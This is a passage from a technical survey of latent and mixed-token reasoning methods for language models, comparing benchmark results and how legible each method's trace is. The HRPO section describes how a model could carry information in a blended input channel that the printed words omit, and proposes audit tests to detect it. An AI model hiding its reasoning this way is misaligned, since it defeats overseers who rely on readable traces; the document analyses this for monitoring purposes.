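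With SofT-GRPO, Llama's traces were about one-seventh as long as with word training, at the same accuracy, while both DeepSeek models wrote slightly or moderately longer ones. Training with soft tokens therefore does not generally shorten reasoning. SofT-GRPO also took two to three times as long to train.

Most of the mixtures in these traces are close to a single word. Zheng and colleagues keep only the five most likely words and set the noise temperature to 0.1. In the earlier example, the second word got a weight of 0.77 at a temperature of 0.5; at 0.1, the same noise gives it 0.998. Even when two words are equally likely, the smaller weight is more than a tenth in only about 11% of draws. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25, and also when they stopped filtering out unlikely words. Reinforcement learning seems to work here as long as most steps are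 close to ordinary words. A transcript of the top words is then fairly complete, though exceptions such as the mixture of "Yeah" and "No" would be worth a reader's attention.

Zheng and colleagues report that SofT-GRPO beats Butt and colleagues' method by 47.2% to 41.3% on MATH-500 with the 3B Llama model, but the 41.3% comes from reasoning in noisy soft tokens, which isn't that method's best setting. The same soft-trained model scored 44.7% with words, and a fuzzy-trained one 46.5%. Butt and colleagues also capped reasoning at 512 tokens, while Zheng and colleagues allowed 32,768. Zheng and colleagues tested their own soft-trained models only with soft tokens, so we don't know whether those models would do equally well with words.

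### Drawing several words and merging them

Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, use no artificial noise. At each step, the model draws $K$ words independently from its usual probabilities, and the program merges their embeddings into one input. Because the draws are independent, the probability of the step is the product of the probabilities of the drawn words, and the log-probability of a whole trace is a sum:

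$$\log \pi(c \mid q) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \pi(k_{i,j} \mid q, c_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the sequence of merged tokens, and $k_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th word drawn at step $i$. If three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of drawing the first word once and then the second twice is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054. A simple average gives these two words weights of one third and two thirds. By default, Tang and colleagues weight the distinct words by the model's probabilities, which gives two thirds and one third. Their printed formula also multiplies by the number of times each word appears, but that would triple the input when all three draws agree, so it is presumably a mistake. Simple averaging and probability weighting scored about the same.

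When one word has most of the probability, the draws usually match, and the step uses a single ordinary word instead of a mixture. Three draws match 24% of the time at the probabilities above, and 94% of the time when the top word has a probability of 0.98.

Tang and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models with $K = 3$. The table gives average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Words, untrained | Gumbel mixtures, untrained | Merged draws, untrained | Words, trained | Merged draws, trained |
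|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.8% | 31.0% | not reported | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| 7B | 35.8% | 40.3% | 40.5% | 37.7% | 41.6% |

At 7B parameters, most of the advantage of merged draws over words appears before any training, so it comes mainly from how the model reasons at test time. Reinforcement learning then adds only 1.1 points to merged draws, compared with 2.0 points to words.

The length limit may explain much of that gain. Tang and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, and the untrained 7B model scored 15.7% on AIME 2024 when reasoning in words. Zheng and colleagues allowed the same model 32,768 tokens, and it used 13,121 on average and scored 55.7%. Under the shorter limit, many attempts must end before the model reaches an answer, so any method that finishes sooner will look more accurate. Raising the limit to 5,120 tokens for reasoning in words lifted the average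 score from 35.8% to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% for merged draws at the lower limit. Zheng and colleagues also found no benefit from untrained Gumbel mixtures on this 7B model under their longer limit. Finishing sooner is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model reasons better when it has enough tokens.

The same caution applies to the results for many attempts. On AIME 2025, the 7B model solved about 55% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts with merged draws, compared with about 40% for the model trained on words. The test has 30 problems, so the gap is four or five problems.

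A merged trace is easier to record than one with added noise, because each step contains at most three words. Tang and colleagues print a full example about six cars choosing between three lanes. Many merged words are near-synonyms, such as "approaching" and "arriving", or different ways to start a sentence, but others change the content. The answer is 540, which the model can also write as 3! × S(6,3), and at several points the trace appears to merge the digits 5 and 3. The text then continues in one place with "40", which makes sense only after the 5, and in another with "! * S(6,3)", which makes sense only after the 3. The model seems to have dropped one of the digits each time, and the reader can tell which from the text that follows.

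### Blending the distribution into a sampled word

A simpler way to restore chance is to sample one real word at every step, print it, and add other information to its embedding. In Mixture of Inputs, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, do this without training. They treat the model's probabilities as a prior belief about the right mixture and the sampled word as an observation that updates it. The resulting weights are

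$$w_i = \frac{H p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\, y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. $H$ is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, $\log |V|$, so it lies between 0 and 1. When the model is certain, $H$ is 0 and the input is just the sampled word. Zhuang and colleagues say that the weights approach the full distribution as $H$ approaches 1, but by their formula that happens only if $\beta$ is 0. At their standard setting of $\beta = 1$, the distribution never gets more than half the weight.

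In practice the distribution should get much less weight. The largest possible entropy for QwQ-32B's vocabulary is 11.9. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, so $H$ is about 0.075. If the model samples the first word, the three words get weights of about 0.985, 0.011 and 0.004. The whole distribution would get less than 1% of the weight at an entropy of 0.18, the average that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured in this model's soft traces.

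Zhuang and colleagues tested four models of 27 to 49 billion parameters on competition mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, science questions and code. The method matched or beat ordinary sampling in all 16 combinations of model and task, by 1.8 points on average. For QwQ-32B, AIME accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.0%, about two more problems out of 90, and the model's average over the four tasks rose from 72.9% to 74.2%. Feeding back the full distribution without the sampled word lowered that average to 61.0%.

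It is odd that such a small change to the input helps so consistently. For the two mathematical tasks, Zhuang and colleagues report results from the best of many settings, and the extra parameter $\beta$ gave their method six times as many settings to choose from as ordinary sampling. This could explain some of the gains on those tasks, but it can't explain the gains in science and code, where they fixed the settings in advance. The failure of the full distribution is easier to interpret, and it agrees with the poor results for plain soft tokens in the previous section.

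### A learned gate

Hybrid reasoning policy optimization (HRPO), from Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, learns how much to blend. If $\hat{e}$ is the embedding of the sampled word and $h$ is the added information, the next input is

$$e_{t+1} = a \odot \hat{e} + \sqrt{1 - a^2} \odot (i \odot h)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The gates $a$ and $i$ each hold one number between 0 and 1 per entry, and small learned functions compute both gates from $\hat{e}$. The model uses the blend only during reasoning and writes its answer in ordinary words.

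Yue and colleagues describe $h$ as hidden-state information, but it is a rescaled soft token. They convert the hidden state to next-word probabilities, use these to take a weighted average of the word embeddings, and divide the result by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights become 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15. They don't feed the hidden state back directly because that made models repeat themselves and lose coherence.

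Sampling a real word solves the probability problem. Given the earlier words, the model's parameters determine every $h$, so training needs only the usual log-probabilities of the words. But updating the parameters also changes every $h$, so HRPO uses each attempt for only one update.

Training starts with $a$ close to 1, so the input is almost entirely the sampled word. Yue and colleagues say that $a$ then converges to an "optimum range" in which the input draws on both sources. The second source can still contribute noticeably when $a$ is close to 1, because its term is scaled by $\sqrt{1 - a^2}$. This factor is 0.14 at $a = 0.99$ and 0.44 at $a = 0.9$. If the first word is sampled and $i$ is fully open, the probabilities above give the second word a weight of 0.06 at $a = 0.99$ and 0.19 at $a = 0.9$. The first word's weight is more than 1.1 in both cases.

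The gates depend only on the sampled word, so a given word always opens them by the same amount, however confident the model was in it. An auditor could therefore run the whole vocabulary through a trained model's gates and list the words that let in the most extra information.

On five question-answering sets, with three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, a 1.5B Qwen model trained with HRPO gave an exactly correct answer 33.7% of the time. The best word-only reinforcement learning method, PPO, reached 30.7%. A 3B model scored 38.0% with HRPO and 36.7% with GRPO, the best word-only method at that size. These gains are smaller than the differences between the two word-only methods, since PPO beat GRPO by 4.6 points on the smaller model and lost by 1.6 on the larger one. The questions also depend more on finding facts than on long reasoning. Without retrieved passages, a 7B Qwen model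 scored 21.9% when it answered directly and 13.4% with a chain of thought.

### What the visible words are worth

Yue and colleagues say that HRPO-trained models "remain interpretable". This is reasonable if "interpretable" means legible, because the trace consists of words that the model sampled and then took as input. They also report shorter responses and cross-lingual patterns that they find intriguing. Reading a trace that switches languages requires knowing all of them, but machine translation makes this a small obstacle.

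It is harder to judge whether the words fully account for the reasoning. In Jerry's problem, the transcript might read "Each girl" while the input also puts some weight on "game", which a later step could use. This is unlikely to matter much with Mixture of Inputs, because the model never trained on blends, the extra weight is tiny, and the same model does nearly as well without it.

HRPO gives more cause for concern because its model can learn to use the second channel. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not discourage the model from passing information that the words omit. For example, a model could give an odd word a 1% probability whenever some condition holds. That word would appear in the text about once in a hundred such steps, but it would enter the input every time. There is no evidence that HRPO models do this, and a training penalty works against it by comparing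 the model with a reference copy that reads only the printed words, which favours text that makes sense without the second channel.

The test suggested for soft tokens applies here too. The program would feed the words of a finished trace back to the model with the gate closed and check whether the answer stays the same. If it changes, closing the gate at one step at a time would show where the words leave out information that affects the answer.

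## Contemplation tokens: dense vectors in place of reasoning steps

Mixing words puts more information into each reasoning step, but the model still takes roughly one step for every word it would have written. Replacing a whole sentence with one vector would take far fewer steps, but it is hard to decide what the vector should contain because no dataset has examples of good ones. In December 2024, Cheng and Van Durme proposed running a model on a full written chain of reasoning, saving some of the hidden states it computes, and training the model to produce those states directly from the question.

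Cheng and Van Durme use "contemplation token" for any extra position that gives a model room to compute before it answers. A contemplation token is contentful if it is meaningful text or if its hidden state derives from meaningful text, and noncontentful otherwise. The words of a chain of thought are contentful, filler dots and pause tokens are noncontentful, and a vector that imitates the hidden state at a word is contentful. Coconut's vectors are harder to place, since they replace text but nothing trains them to match it. Cheng and Van Durme list Coconut as contentful in a table, but in the text they call written chain of thought the only earlier contentful method. The label describes where a vector's training signal came from, so a contentful vector may still have lost the content, or the model may ignore it.

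### Choosing which hidden states to imitate

Compressed Chain of Thought (CCoT) runs the original model on a question, a written chain of $m$ tokens and an answer, and saves the hidden states at every layer. It then keeps the states at $k = \lceil r m \rceil$ positions in the chain, where $r$ is the fraction to keep. Jerry's working has 53 tokens, so $r = 0.1$ keeps six positions and $r = 0.05$ keeps three. A small linear scorer, borrowed from earlier work on compressing long documents, picks the positions using the states at layer 3. Evenly spaced positions worked about as well.

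Cheng and Van Durme had found that a model fine-tuned to answer from the question and these few saved states did as well as one that used the whole chain. One possible reason is that the state at the full stop after "96 hours" already contains the answer. The finding shows that a few states can hold the information needed to answer once the model has read the chain, but not that a model can produce those states without the chain, as CCoT must.

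### Generating the vectors and the answer

CCoT trains two sets of small add-on weights for Llama-2-7B-chat. The first set generates the vectors. To produce each one, the model takes as input the layer-15 hidden state from the previous position, starting with the last token of the question. For each layer $l$, training minimises the distance between the saved state $z_i^l$ and the model's version $\hat{z}_i^l$:

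$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sigma^2(z_i^l)}\, \text{MSE}(z_i^l, \hat{z}_i^l)$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target's entries. Dividing by the variance puts layers with large and small values on the same scale. For example, if the target is (2, −2) and the model produces (1, −1), the MSE is 1 and the variance is 4, so the loss is 0.25. If both vectors are ten times smaller, the loss is still 0.25. Training proceeds one layer at a time and freezes each layer before moving to the next.

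Feeding back layer 15, near the middle of the network, works much better than feeding back an early or late layer. With $r = 0.05$, layer 15 gave 15.1% accuracy on GSM8K, while layers 3 and 31 gave 8.7% and 9.2%, about the same as no reasoning (8.9%). Cheng and Van Durme suspect that early layers mostly describe the current token and late layers the next one, while middle layers hold more general information.

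In the first stage, the inputs are the saved states, so the model never builds on its own mistakes. In the second stage, the model instead generates a sequence of vectors, each from the one before, and the second set of weights learns to predict the answer from the question and those vectors. This stage also updates the vector generator, but only in layers above layer 15, because updating all of them lowered accuracy.

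Since it isn't known in advance how long the written chain would have been, a small classifier uses each new vector's final-layer state to determine whether to generate another. Generation also stops if it reaches a limit of $200r$ vectors, which is 20 at $r = 0.1$ and 10 at $r = 0.05$. The model then writes the answer in ordinary words.

### An early result

Cheng and Van Durme tested CCoT on GSM8K after fine-tuning it on the roughly 9,000 reasoning chains that come with the dataset. Times are averages per question on one Nvidia A100 processor.

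| Reasoning before the answer | Text tokens per extra position | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.9% | 0.33 s |
| Pause tokens | 20 | 9.2% | 0.35 s |
| Pause tokens | 10 | 9.9% | 0.37 s |
| CCoT vectors | 20 | 15.1% | 0.49 s |
| CCoT vectors | 10 | 17.9% | 0.78 s |
| Full written chain | 1 | 31.5% | 8.10 s |

At a compression ratio of ten to one, CCoT recovers about 40% of the accuracy gained by writing out the reasoning chain, in about a tenth of the time. It clearly beats pause tokens, but pause tokens are at a disadvantage here because Cheng and Van Durme, like Su and colleagues, added them only during fine-tuning.

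The CCoT paper explains the difference in terms of depth. Pause tokens, like filler dots, add no sequential steps, but each CCoT vector depends on the one before, so six vectors fed back from layer 15 add about 90 layers of sequential computation. In a 32-layer model, 53 written tokens provide far more, about 1,700 layers, although much of that computation goes into wording.

Adding more vectors doesn't close the gap, because accuracy levels off at around $r = 0.2$. Cheng and Van Durme suggest that each vector passes its errors on to the next, and their experiment with saved states supports this. Accuracy did not drop when the model answered from the true states, so the loss must come mainly from generating them. The experiment covers one model that solves fewer than a third of the problems even when it reasons in full text, so it is best read as showing that the approach can work.

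Cheng and Van Durme also hope that tying the vectors to text will let someone decode the original chain from them. CCoT doesn't include a decoder, and its targets make decoding awkward. If the saved state at a comma summarises three calculations, a reader can't tell from its position which one the vector is supposed to represent.

### One vector for one written step

Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, assign each vector its own piece of text. They divide the written chain into spans, usually one calculation or sentence each, and train the first vector to represent the first span, the second vector the second span, and so on. The target is a set of weights over the vocabulary. For a span of $S$ tokens $r^1, \dots, r^S$, it is

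$$\text{mux}(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{S} \alpha_j\, \text{onehot}(r^j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\rho^{\,j-1}}{\sum_{l=1}^{S} \rho^{\,l-1}}$$

where onehot gives a weight of 1 to one token and 0 to the rest. With their default of $\rho = 0.9$, the span "8 × 2 = 16" gives "8" a weight of 0.24, "×" 0.22, "2" 0.20, "=" 0.18 and "16" 0.16. The declining weights preserve the order. With equal weights, "8 × 2 = 16" and "2 × 8 = 16" would have the same target.

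A token that appears twice gets the sum of its two weights. In "8 + 8 = 16", for example, "8" gets 0.44. The span is exactly recoverable as long as no two different sets of positions have the same total weight. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this holds for every fraction $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough for the spans in their experiments, which have at most 11 tokens.

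During training, the model's output layer turns each vector into probabilities over the vocabulary, and the loss measures how far these are from the target. Two other loss terms reward a correct answer and pull the hidden state just before the answer towards that of a model that reads the full chain. At inference, the model feeds back the hidden vector itself, as Coconut does. A target can look like a soft token because it also combines several words, but those words are consecutive parts of one statement, whereas a soft token's words are alternatives for a single position.

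The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with six vectors, after training on chains that contain only equations. The strongest earlier latent method is CODI for GPT-2 and SIM-CoT for the Llama models. SIM-CoT trains each vector by having a second language model reconstruct the matching step.

| Model | No reasoning | Best earlier latent method | MUX | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
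| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.9% | 56.1% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.3% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 64.1% | 68.1% | 71.7% |

Suleymanzade and colleagues report that MUX has the best latent result in all 32 of their comparisons, including two ties. Written chains still score higher on GSM8K for every model except GPT-2. With natural-language chains, which average 62 tokens, the 1B model scores 50.3% using six vectors and 53.2% using text. Each vector replaces about ten tokens, as in CCoT's better setting, but MUX keeps far more of the accuracy gained from written reasoning. MUX also had about forty times as many training examples, so the choice of target can't explain the whole difference.

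Supervising the vectors does matter, however. In an ablation on the 1B model, accuracy rose from 32.7% with no text targets to 48.2% when all six vectors had one. Preserving word order matters less, because most equations are easy to reassemble from their parts. Declining weights, which preserve order, scored 57.2%, compared with 54.2% for equal weights.

### What the alignment offers a reader

To check a vector in CCoT, a reader would first have to work out what it was meant to contain. In MUX, each vector should represent the corresponding reasoning step. For example, projecting the third vector onto the vocabulary should give the third step's numbers and signs in roughly the right order.

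Suleymanzade and colleagues tested this on the 1B model by taking the five most likely tokens for each vector. These included 68.6% of the tokens in the matching step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five tokens can't cover a step such as 600 × 30 / 100 = 180, which has seven different ones. However, some matches are easy, such as the equals sign. The five tokens overlapped most with the correct step in 70.2% of cases, and in the rest they matched another step at least as well. A reader could often get the right numbers from these tokens, but couldn't rely on them to reconstruct the argument.

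Exact recovery is guaranteed only for the target, which a trained vector approximates. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a small network to recover whole spans, but gave it the ideal targets instead of the model's vectors. The alignment also weakens when the number of steps isn't six. Longer chains have several steps merged into one vector. Jerry's working has four steps, so two vectors have no text to match. Training shapes those two only through the answer and the hidden state before it.

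Even a vector that matches its target can contain more than the projection shows, because small differences among very unlikely words barely affect the loss. One proof in *MUX* relies on this extra content to show that a sequence of vectors can search a graph. The vectors store all the nodes visited so far as well as the newly reached ones, although the target lists only the new ones.

The search experiments are nonetheless the best evidence so far that one vector can hold several readable alternatives. In one task, the model gets a list of whole numbers and must choose a plus or minus sign for each to reach the smallest total that isn't negative. For 3, 5 and 7, the answer is 1, from 3 + 5 − 7. After the first two numbers, the possible totals are −8, −2, 2 and 8, and a single vector can represent all four. MUX scored 99.6%, Coconut 92.8% and written chains 84.6%. The top five words for each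 vector covered 90.4% of the reachable totals, so most vectors must have had only a few totals to represent. Untrained soft tokens mostly follow one path, so keeping several seems to require training for it.

It is less clear whether the answer depends on what a reader sees in the vectors. Suleymanzade and colleagues point out that MUX attends more to its vectors than CODI does when it starts to answer. But both models attend to the vectors less than they would if attention were spread evenly. On the paper's scale, where 1 is an even share, MUX scores 0.63 and CODI 0.54.

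### Compressing text after writing it

CCoT and MUX save time by never writing out the chain of thought. Other methods let the model reason in words and then compress that text, so that later steps have less to process. The two approaches look alike in a diagram of a mixed trace, but only the second produces reasoning text that a person can read.

*HybridCoT* (Shen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) interleaves latent and text tokens. It keeps critical text, such as mathematical operations, in the model's context and compresses the surrounding explanation. On competition mathematics, it reports 94% of the performance of a text-only model with 1.97 times less inference compute. *Thinking Without Words* describes the design as balancing efficiency with partial interpretability.

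It matters whether HybridCoT ever writes the explanation it compresses. According to Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, it does. They report that HybridCoT generates each block of text in full, compresses it into latent tokens, and keeps only the spans that a language model has marked as mathematics. This would shorten the context without reducing the number of decoding steps. (Their own method, VITAL, never writes the text that its latent steps replace.)

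The abstract of *HybridCoT* is compatible with this account but doesn't state the order. It compares the method with LightThinker, which compresses text after writing it, but also mentions "shortening reasoning paths", which could account for some of the saving. Zhou and colleagues' description is specific and probably right, but second-hand.

In *HybridThinker* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a step in words, then processes nine special memory tokens that can attend to it. HybridThinker keeps the cached vectors at those nine positions for the rest of the trace. LightThinker deletes the step's text from the cache immediately, but HybridThinker leaves it there for the next three steps, in case the model needs an exact number or condition from it. HybridAgent, the tool-using system of Zou and colleagues, keeps the cached entries for both its text and its latent steps across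 turns.

Keeping the text of recent steps for a while creates a problem in training, because a model that can always read those steps directly has little need to learn to use the memory tokens. So in each training example, HybridThinker leaves the text of two randomly chosen steps visible to later steps and hides the rest, so that later steps can get the hidden content only through the memory tokens. Leaving every recent step visible during training gave slightly lower accuracy and took 47% more time, apparently because the model kept going back to the question. On one problem, that model needed 37 steps and wrote "wait" 20 times, while the model trained with hidden steps needed 13 steps.

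The table gives results for a 7B Qwen model. Peak memory is the largest number of tokens in the cache, and time is relative to the model that keeps all its text.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | GPQA | BBH | Average | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all text | 90.8% | 65.9% | 37.4% | 81.0% | 68.8% | 100% | 3,299 |
| LightThinker | 87.3% | 60.7% | 37.4% | 66.5% | 62.9% | 81% | 1,115 |
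| HybridThinker | 90.6% | 63.4% | 48.0% | 73.1% | 68.8% | 80% | 1,264 |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that HybridThinker matches the uncompressed model, but the averages match only because a gain of 10.6 points on GPQA offsets a loss of 7.9 points on BBH and smaller losses elsewhere. The GPQA scores are consistent with a set of 198 questions, on which the gain would be 21 more correct answers. On the other three benchmarks, HybridThinker averages 3.5 points lower than the uncompressed model. Its advantage over LightThinker is more convincing because it appears on all four benchmarks and also with a Llama model. Discarding each step's text immediately lowers the same trained model's average to 63.3%, so keeping the text temporarily accounts for most of that advantage.

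### Counting passes and readable words

Jerry's problem illustrates the difference between compressing reasoning after writing it out and compressing it instead of writing it out. The table assumes that every method starts from the same four-sentence, 53-token working and that the answer is a separate step. CCoT uses one vector for every ten tokens.

| Method | Forward passes before the answer | Words and signs written | Reasoning positions in memory at the answer |
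|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| LightThinker | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| HybridThinker | 57 | 53 | 73 |
| CCoT | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| MUX | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The two methods that compress after writing need four more passes than plain text, one for each set of memory tokens. HybridThinker also uses more memory here, because it holds 36 memory positions and has so far dropped only the first sentence. The memory saving appears on long traces. HybridThinker's outputs average about 2,500 tokens, and most of that text has left the cache by the end. Each new word still requires a pass, but the pass takes less compute because it attends to fewer positions. HybridThinker also writes shorter traces than the uncompressed model, so compression alone doesn't explain the 20% saving in time.

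If HybridCoT works as Zhou and colleagues describe, it belongs with LightThinker and HybridThinker. It would write all 53 tokens and keep the four equations (20 tokens) in context as text, so a reader could see them in the form that later steps use.

CCoT and MUX cut the number of passes by almost 90% but produce no readable reasoning. Projecting the MUX vectors could recover part of it. At the average rate for equation-only chains, about 14 of the 20 equation tokens would appear among the top candidates. The explanations between the equations would be missing, including the fact that the second 8 is multiplied by hours of practice.

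When a model writes out its reasoning before compressing it, the program can save every word before deleting it from the cache. The log adds almost no overhead and needs no decoder, but later steps may not be working from the text it records. Liu, Zhao and colleagues give an example in which Dasha pays for nine carnival rides at two $2 tickets each, while David buys a $30 bracelet that covers all nine. LightThinker correctly works out that a ride costs $4. That text is deleted from the cache before the model writes its solution, so it relies on compressed memory and uses a price of $8. It concludes that David saves $42, when he saves $6. Someone reading the log could find the error by comparing the two prices, but couldn't have predicted it from the first price, which was correct.

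## Choosing which steps stay in words

Some designs decide in advance which parts of the reasoning will not be written in words. Su and colleagues replace a chain of thought from left to right, regardless of what the opening says, and HybridCoT keeps in words the spans that a language model has marked as mathematics. Other systems decide at each step during generation. Some apply a fixed test to the model's next-word probabilities, while others train the model to choose. The choice matters to readers because a trace that is 95% words can still omit the sentence that explains the rest.

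### Entropy as a switching signal

The fixed tests all use entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind Soft Thinking's stopping rule. Two points in Jerry's problem show how it behaves:

- After "Each", probabilities of 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07 for "girl", "game" and "team" give an entropy of 0.89.
- After "8 × 2 =", probabilities of 0.99 for "16" and 0.01 for "18" give an entropy of 0.06.

"Girl" and "game" lead to different ways of organising the calculation, so the high entropy here reflects a meaningful choice. Entropy can be just as high when the options are interchangeable, such as "so" and "then". Low entropy means only that the model gives one next word most of the probability. That word may still be wrong, and it may have required computation. For example, "16" is nearly certain because the network has just multiplied 8 by 2.

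### Soft tokens when the model is uncertain

*SwiReasoning* (Shi, Asi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between blocks of soft tokens and blocks of ordinary text, without training the model. It uses the entropy at each block's first step as that block's reference value. It leaves a soft block as soon as entropy falls below the reference, on the theory that the model has become more confident and should commit to one path. It leaves a text block when entropy rises above the reference, but not before 512 tokens, because frequent switching lowered accuracy.

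Suppose a soft block opens at an entropy of 0.9 and entropy falls to 0.4 at the next step. The program switches to text and takes 0.4 as the new reference. It then stays in text for at least 512 tokens, whatever the entropy. After that, the first token with entropy above 0.4 opens another soft block.

Under this rule the soft blocks must be very short. Shi and colleagues report up to 151 switches in a trace on the AIME competition problems. That many switches fit within their limit of 38,912 tokens only if they count switches in both directions. The 75 completed text blocks then take up nearly the whole trace, leaving at most about 1% for soft steps, or six or seven steps per soft block.

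So few soft steps seem unlikely to change accuracy much, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Fu and Luo reran SwiReasoning with its official code while testing their own method, SeLaR. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and two years of AIME.

| Model, and who ran the test | Text | SwiReasoning | SeLaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Shi and colleagues | 60.2% | 62.9% | – |
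| Qwen3-1.7B, Fu and Luo | 61.0% | 57.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues | 78.9% | 80.9% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, Fu and Luo | 79.7% | 76.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, SeLaR run by Fu and Luo, the rest by Shi and colleagues | 82.4% | 84.3% | 84.8% |

SwiReasoning outperformed reasoning in text in Shi and colleagues' original tests but did worse in both reruns. On AIME 2024, the 8B model scored 79.2% in the original tests and 60.0% in the rerun. Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs, while the rerun's scores appear to come from single runs on 30 problems. Even so, a gap of about six problems is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

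Tuning explains some of the original gain. At each switch into a soft block, the program mixes in a little of the marker that opens the thinking phase. Shi and colleagues tried eleven strengths for this mixing, and their headline scores for the 1.7B model use the best strength for each benchmark. With one strength for all benchmarks, the best average is 61.9%, and the mean over all eleven strengths is 60.7%, half a point above text.

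Without a cap on switches, SwiReasoning doesn't shorten reasoning. On the 8B model, it used more tokens than text reasoning on all five benchmarks, averaging 8,432 against 8,049. The 57–79% gains in accuracy per token that Shi and colleagues report under tight budgets depend on the cap. Once the model has made half the allowed switches, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker at each switch to text. Once the model exceeds the cap, the program inserts "The final answer is" and permits only a short completion.

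Most of the benefit comes from this forced ending. On GSM8K, the 1.7B model scored 50.6% with 967 tokens when it reasoned in text until it hit a limit. Forced endings raised this to 85.4% with 816 tokens, and adding the soft blocks raised it to 86.8%.

SeLaR decides at each token whether to use a soft token or an ordinary word. Fu and Luo compute the entropy over the three most likely words and divide it by its maximum, log 3, to get a number between 0 and 1. For "girl", "game" and "team", the result is 0.81. If the result is above a threshold, the model receives a soft token shifted away from the most likely word. Otherwise, it receives an ordinary sampled word. The threshold varies by benchmark, from 0.4 on AIME 2024 to 0.7 on GPQA-Diamond, and between 6% and 14% of steps exceed it.

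Restricting soft tokens to these steps helps. When Fu and Luo used them at every step, the 8B average fell from 83.6% to 78.4%, below the average for text alone. The size of SeLaR's advantage over text is uncertain, though. Nearly all of the 8B gain comes from solving six more of 60 AIME problems. In a sensitivity test, apparently on the same model, the best single threshold averaged 80.9%, which would leave a gain of about one point.

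SeLaR replaces words with soft tokens one for one, so it doesn't directly reduce the number of steps. Its correct solutions were between 6% shorter and 2% longer than those from text reasoning. Fu and Luo also point out that comparing the lengths of only correct solutions can be misleading. In their AIME 2024 rerun, SwiReasoning's correct solutions were 20% shorter than those from text reasoning, but it solved fewer and presumably easier problems. Counting incorrect attempts too, it used 33% more tokens per correct answer than text reasoning.

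### Hiding routine steps, or hiding the opening

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a system called HyRea in *Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning*. It first learns from written reasoning chains in which embeddings replace the low-entropy steps. Reinforcement learning with task-specific rewards then adjusts when the model switches between text and embeddings, so the final model need not follow the entropy rule. Zhao and colleagues report that HyRea uses far fewer tokens on mathematical benchmarks, with equal or better accuracy.

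If the aim is shorter traces, a rule that compresses low-entropy steps has far more steps to compress, since about 90% of steps are low-entropy by SeLaR's measure. Later steps can also reconstruct most of the information in a predictable word. The risk is that predictable text can contain a lot of calculation, and the model that Zhu and colleagues trained failed on larger numbers when one vector had to cover too much of it.

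*LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model start with one latent phase and then write the rest in text. In the latent phase, the program uses a fixed matrix to convert each final hidden state into the format of an input embedding and feeds it back to the model. It also checks which word the output layer would assign to that state, but doesn't use the word as input. The model switches to text when this word is a stop marker or when the entropy over possible words exceeds 7, equivalent to an even choice among about 1,100 words. The latent steps stay in the cache, so the model can draw on them as it writes.

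SwiReasoning leaves latent mode when entropy falls, because the model has become more confident, whereas LaTER leaves it when entropy is very high, because further latent search is no longer useful. Li and colleagues found that entropy tends to rise during the latent phase, but that its scale differs by more than a factor of ten between problems. They concede that a single threshold is too coarse.

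Across three models and seven benchmarks, the untrained version reduced total steps, including latent ones, in 19 of 21 comparisons. Accuracy rose in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in three. The best results came from Qwen3-14B, which went from 93.4% to 97.2% on MATH-500 with 17% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025 it solved one more problem out of 30, while average length fell from 15,730 to 10,661 tokens.

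A version with a fixed number of latent steps worked best with only 50 to 60 of them, yet its traces shrank by several thousand tokens, and accuracy fell from 70.0% with text to 63.3%. So few steps can't directly replace that many words, so the text itself must be shorter. Perhaps the latent phase gives the model a plan, so that it tries fewer dead ends, or perhaps the unusual opening just makes it less likely to recheck its work. Putting random vectors in the same positions would help separate the two explanations.

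The trained version targets plans more explicitly. For each problem, a stronger model writes a few sentences describing how to solve it, then a shortened derivation. The training example replaces the plan with about half as many latent positions as the plan had tokens, and keeps the derivation in words. The loss doesn't require these positions to encode the plan. The trained model solved 80.0% of AIME 2025 with 33% fewer tokens than the original model used when reasoning in text.

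### Training the choice

*TARPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a router, a single linear layer that turns the last hidden state into probabilities for two options. The "hard" option samples a word, and the "soft" option feeds back a mixture of the most likely words. During training, the model samples which option to use, so attempts at the same problem differ in where they use words. The reward depends only on the final answer, and a correct one makes both the sampled words and the routing choices in that attempt more likely.

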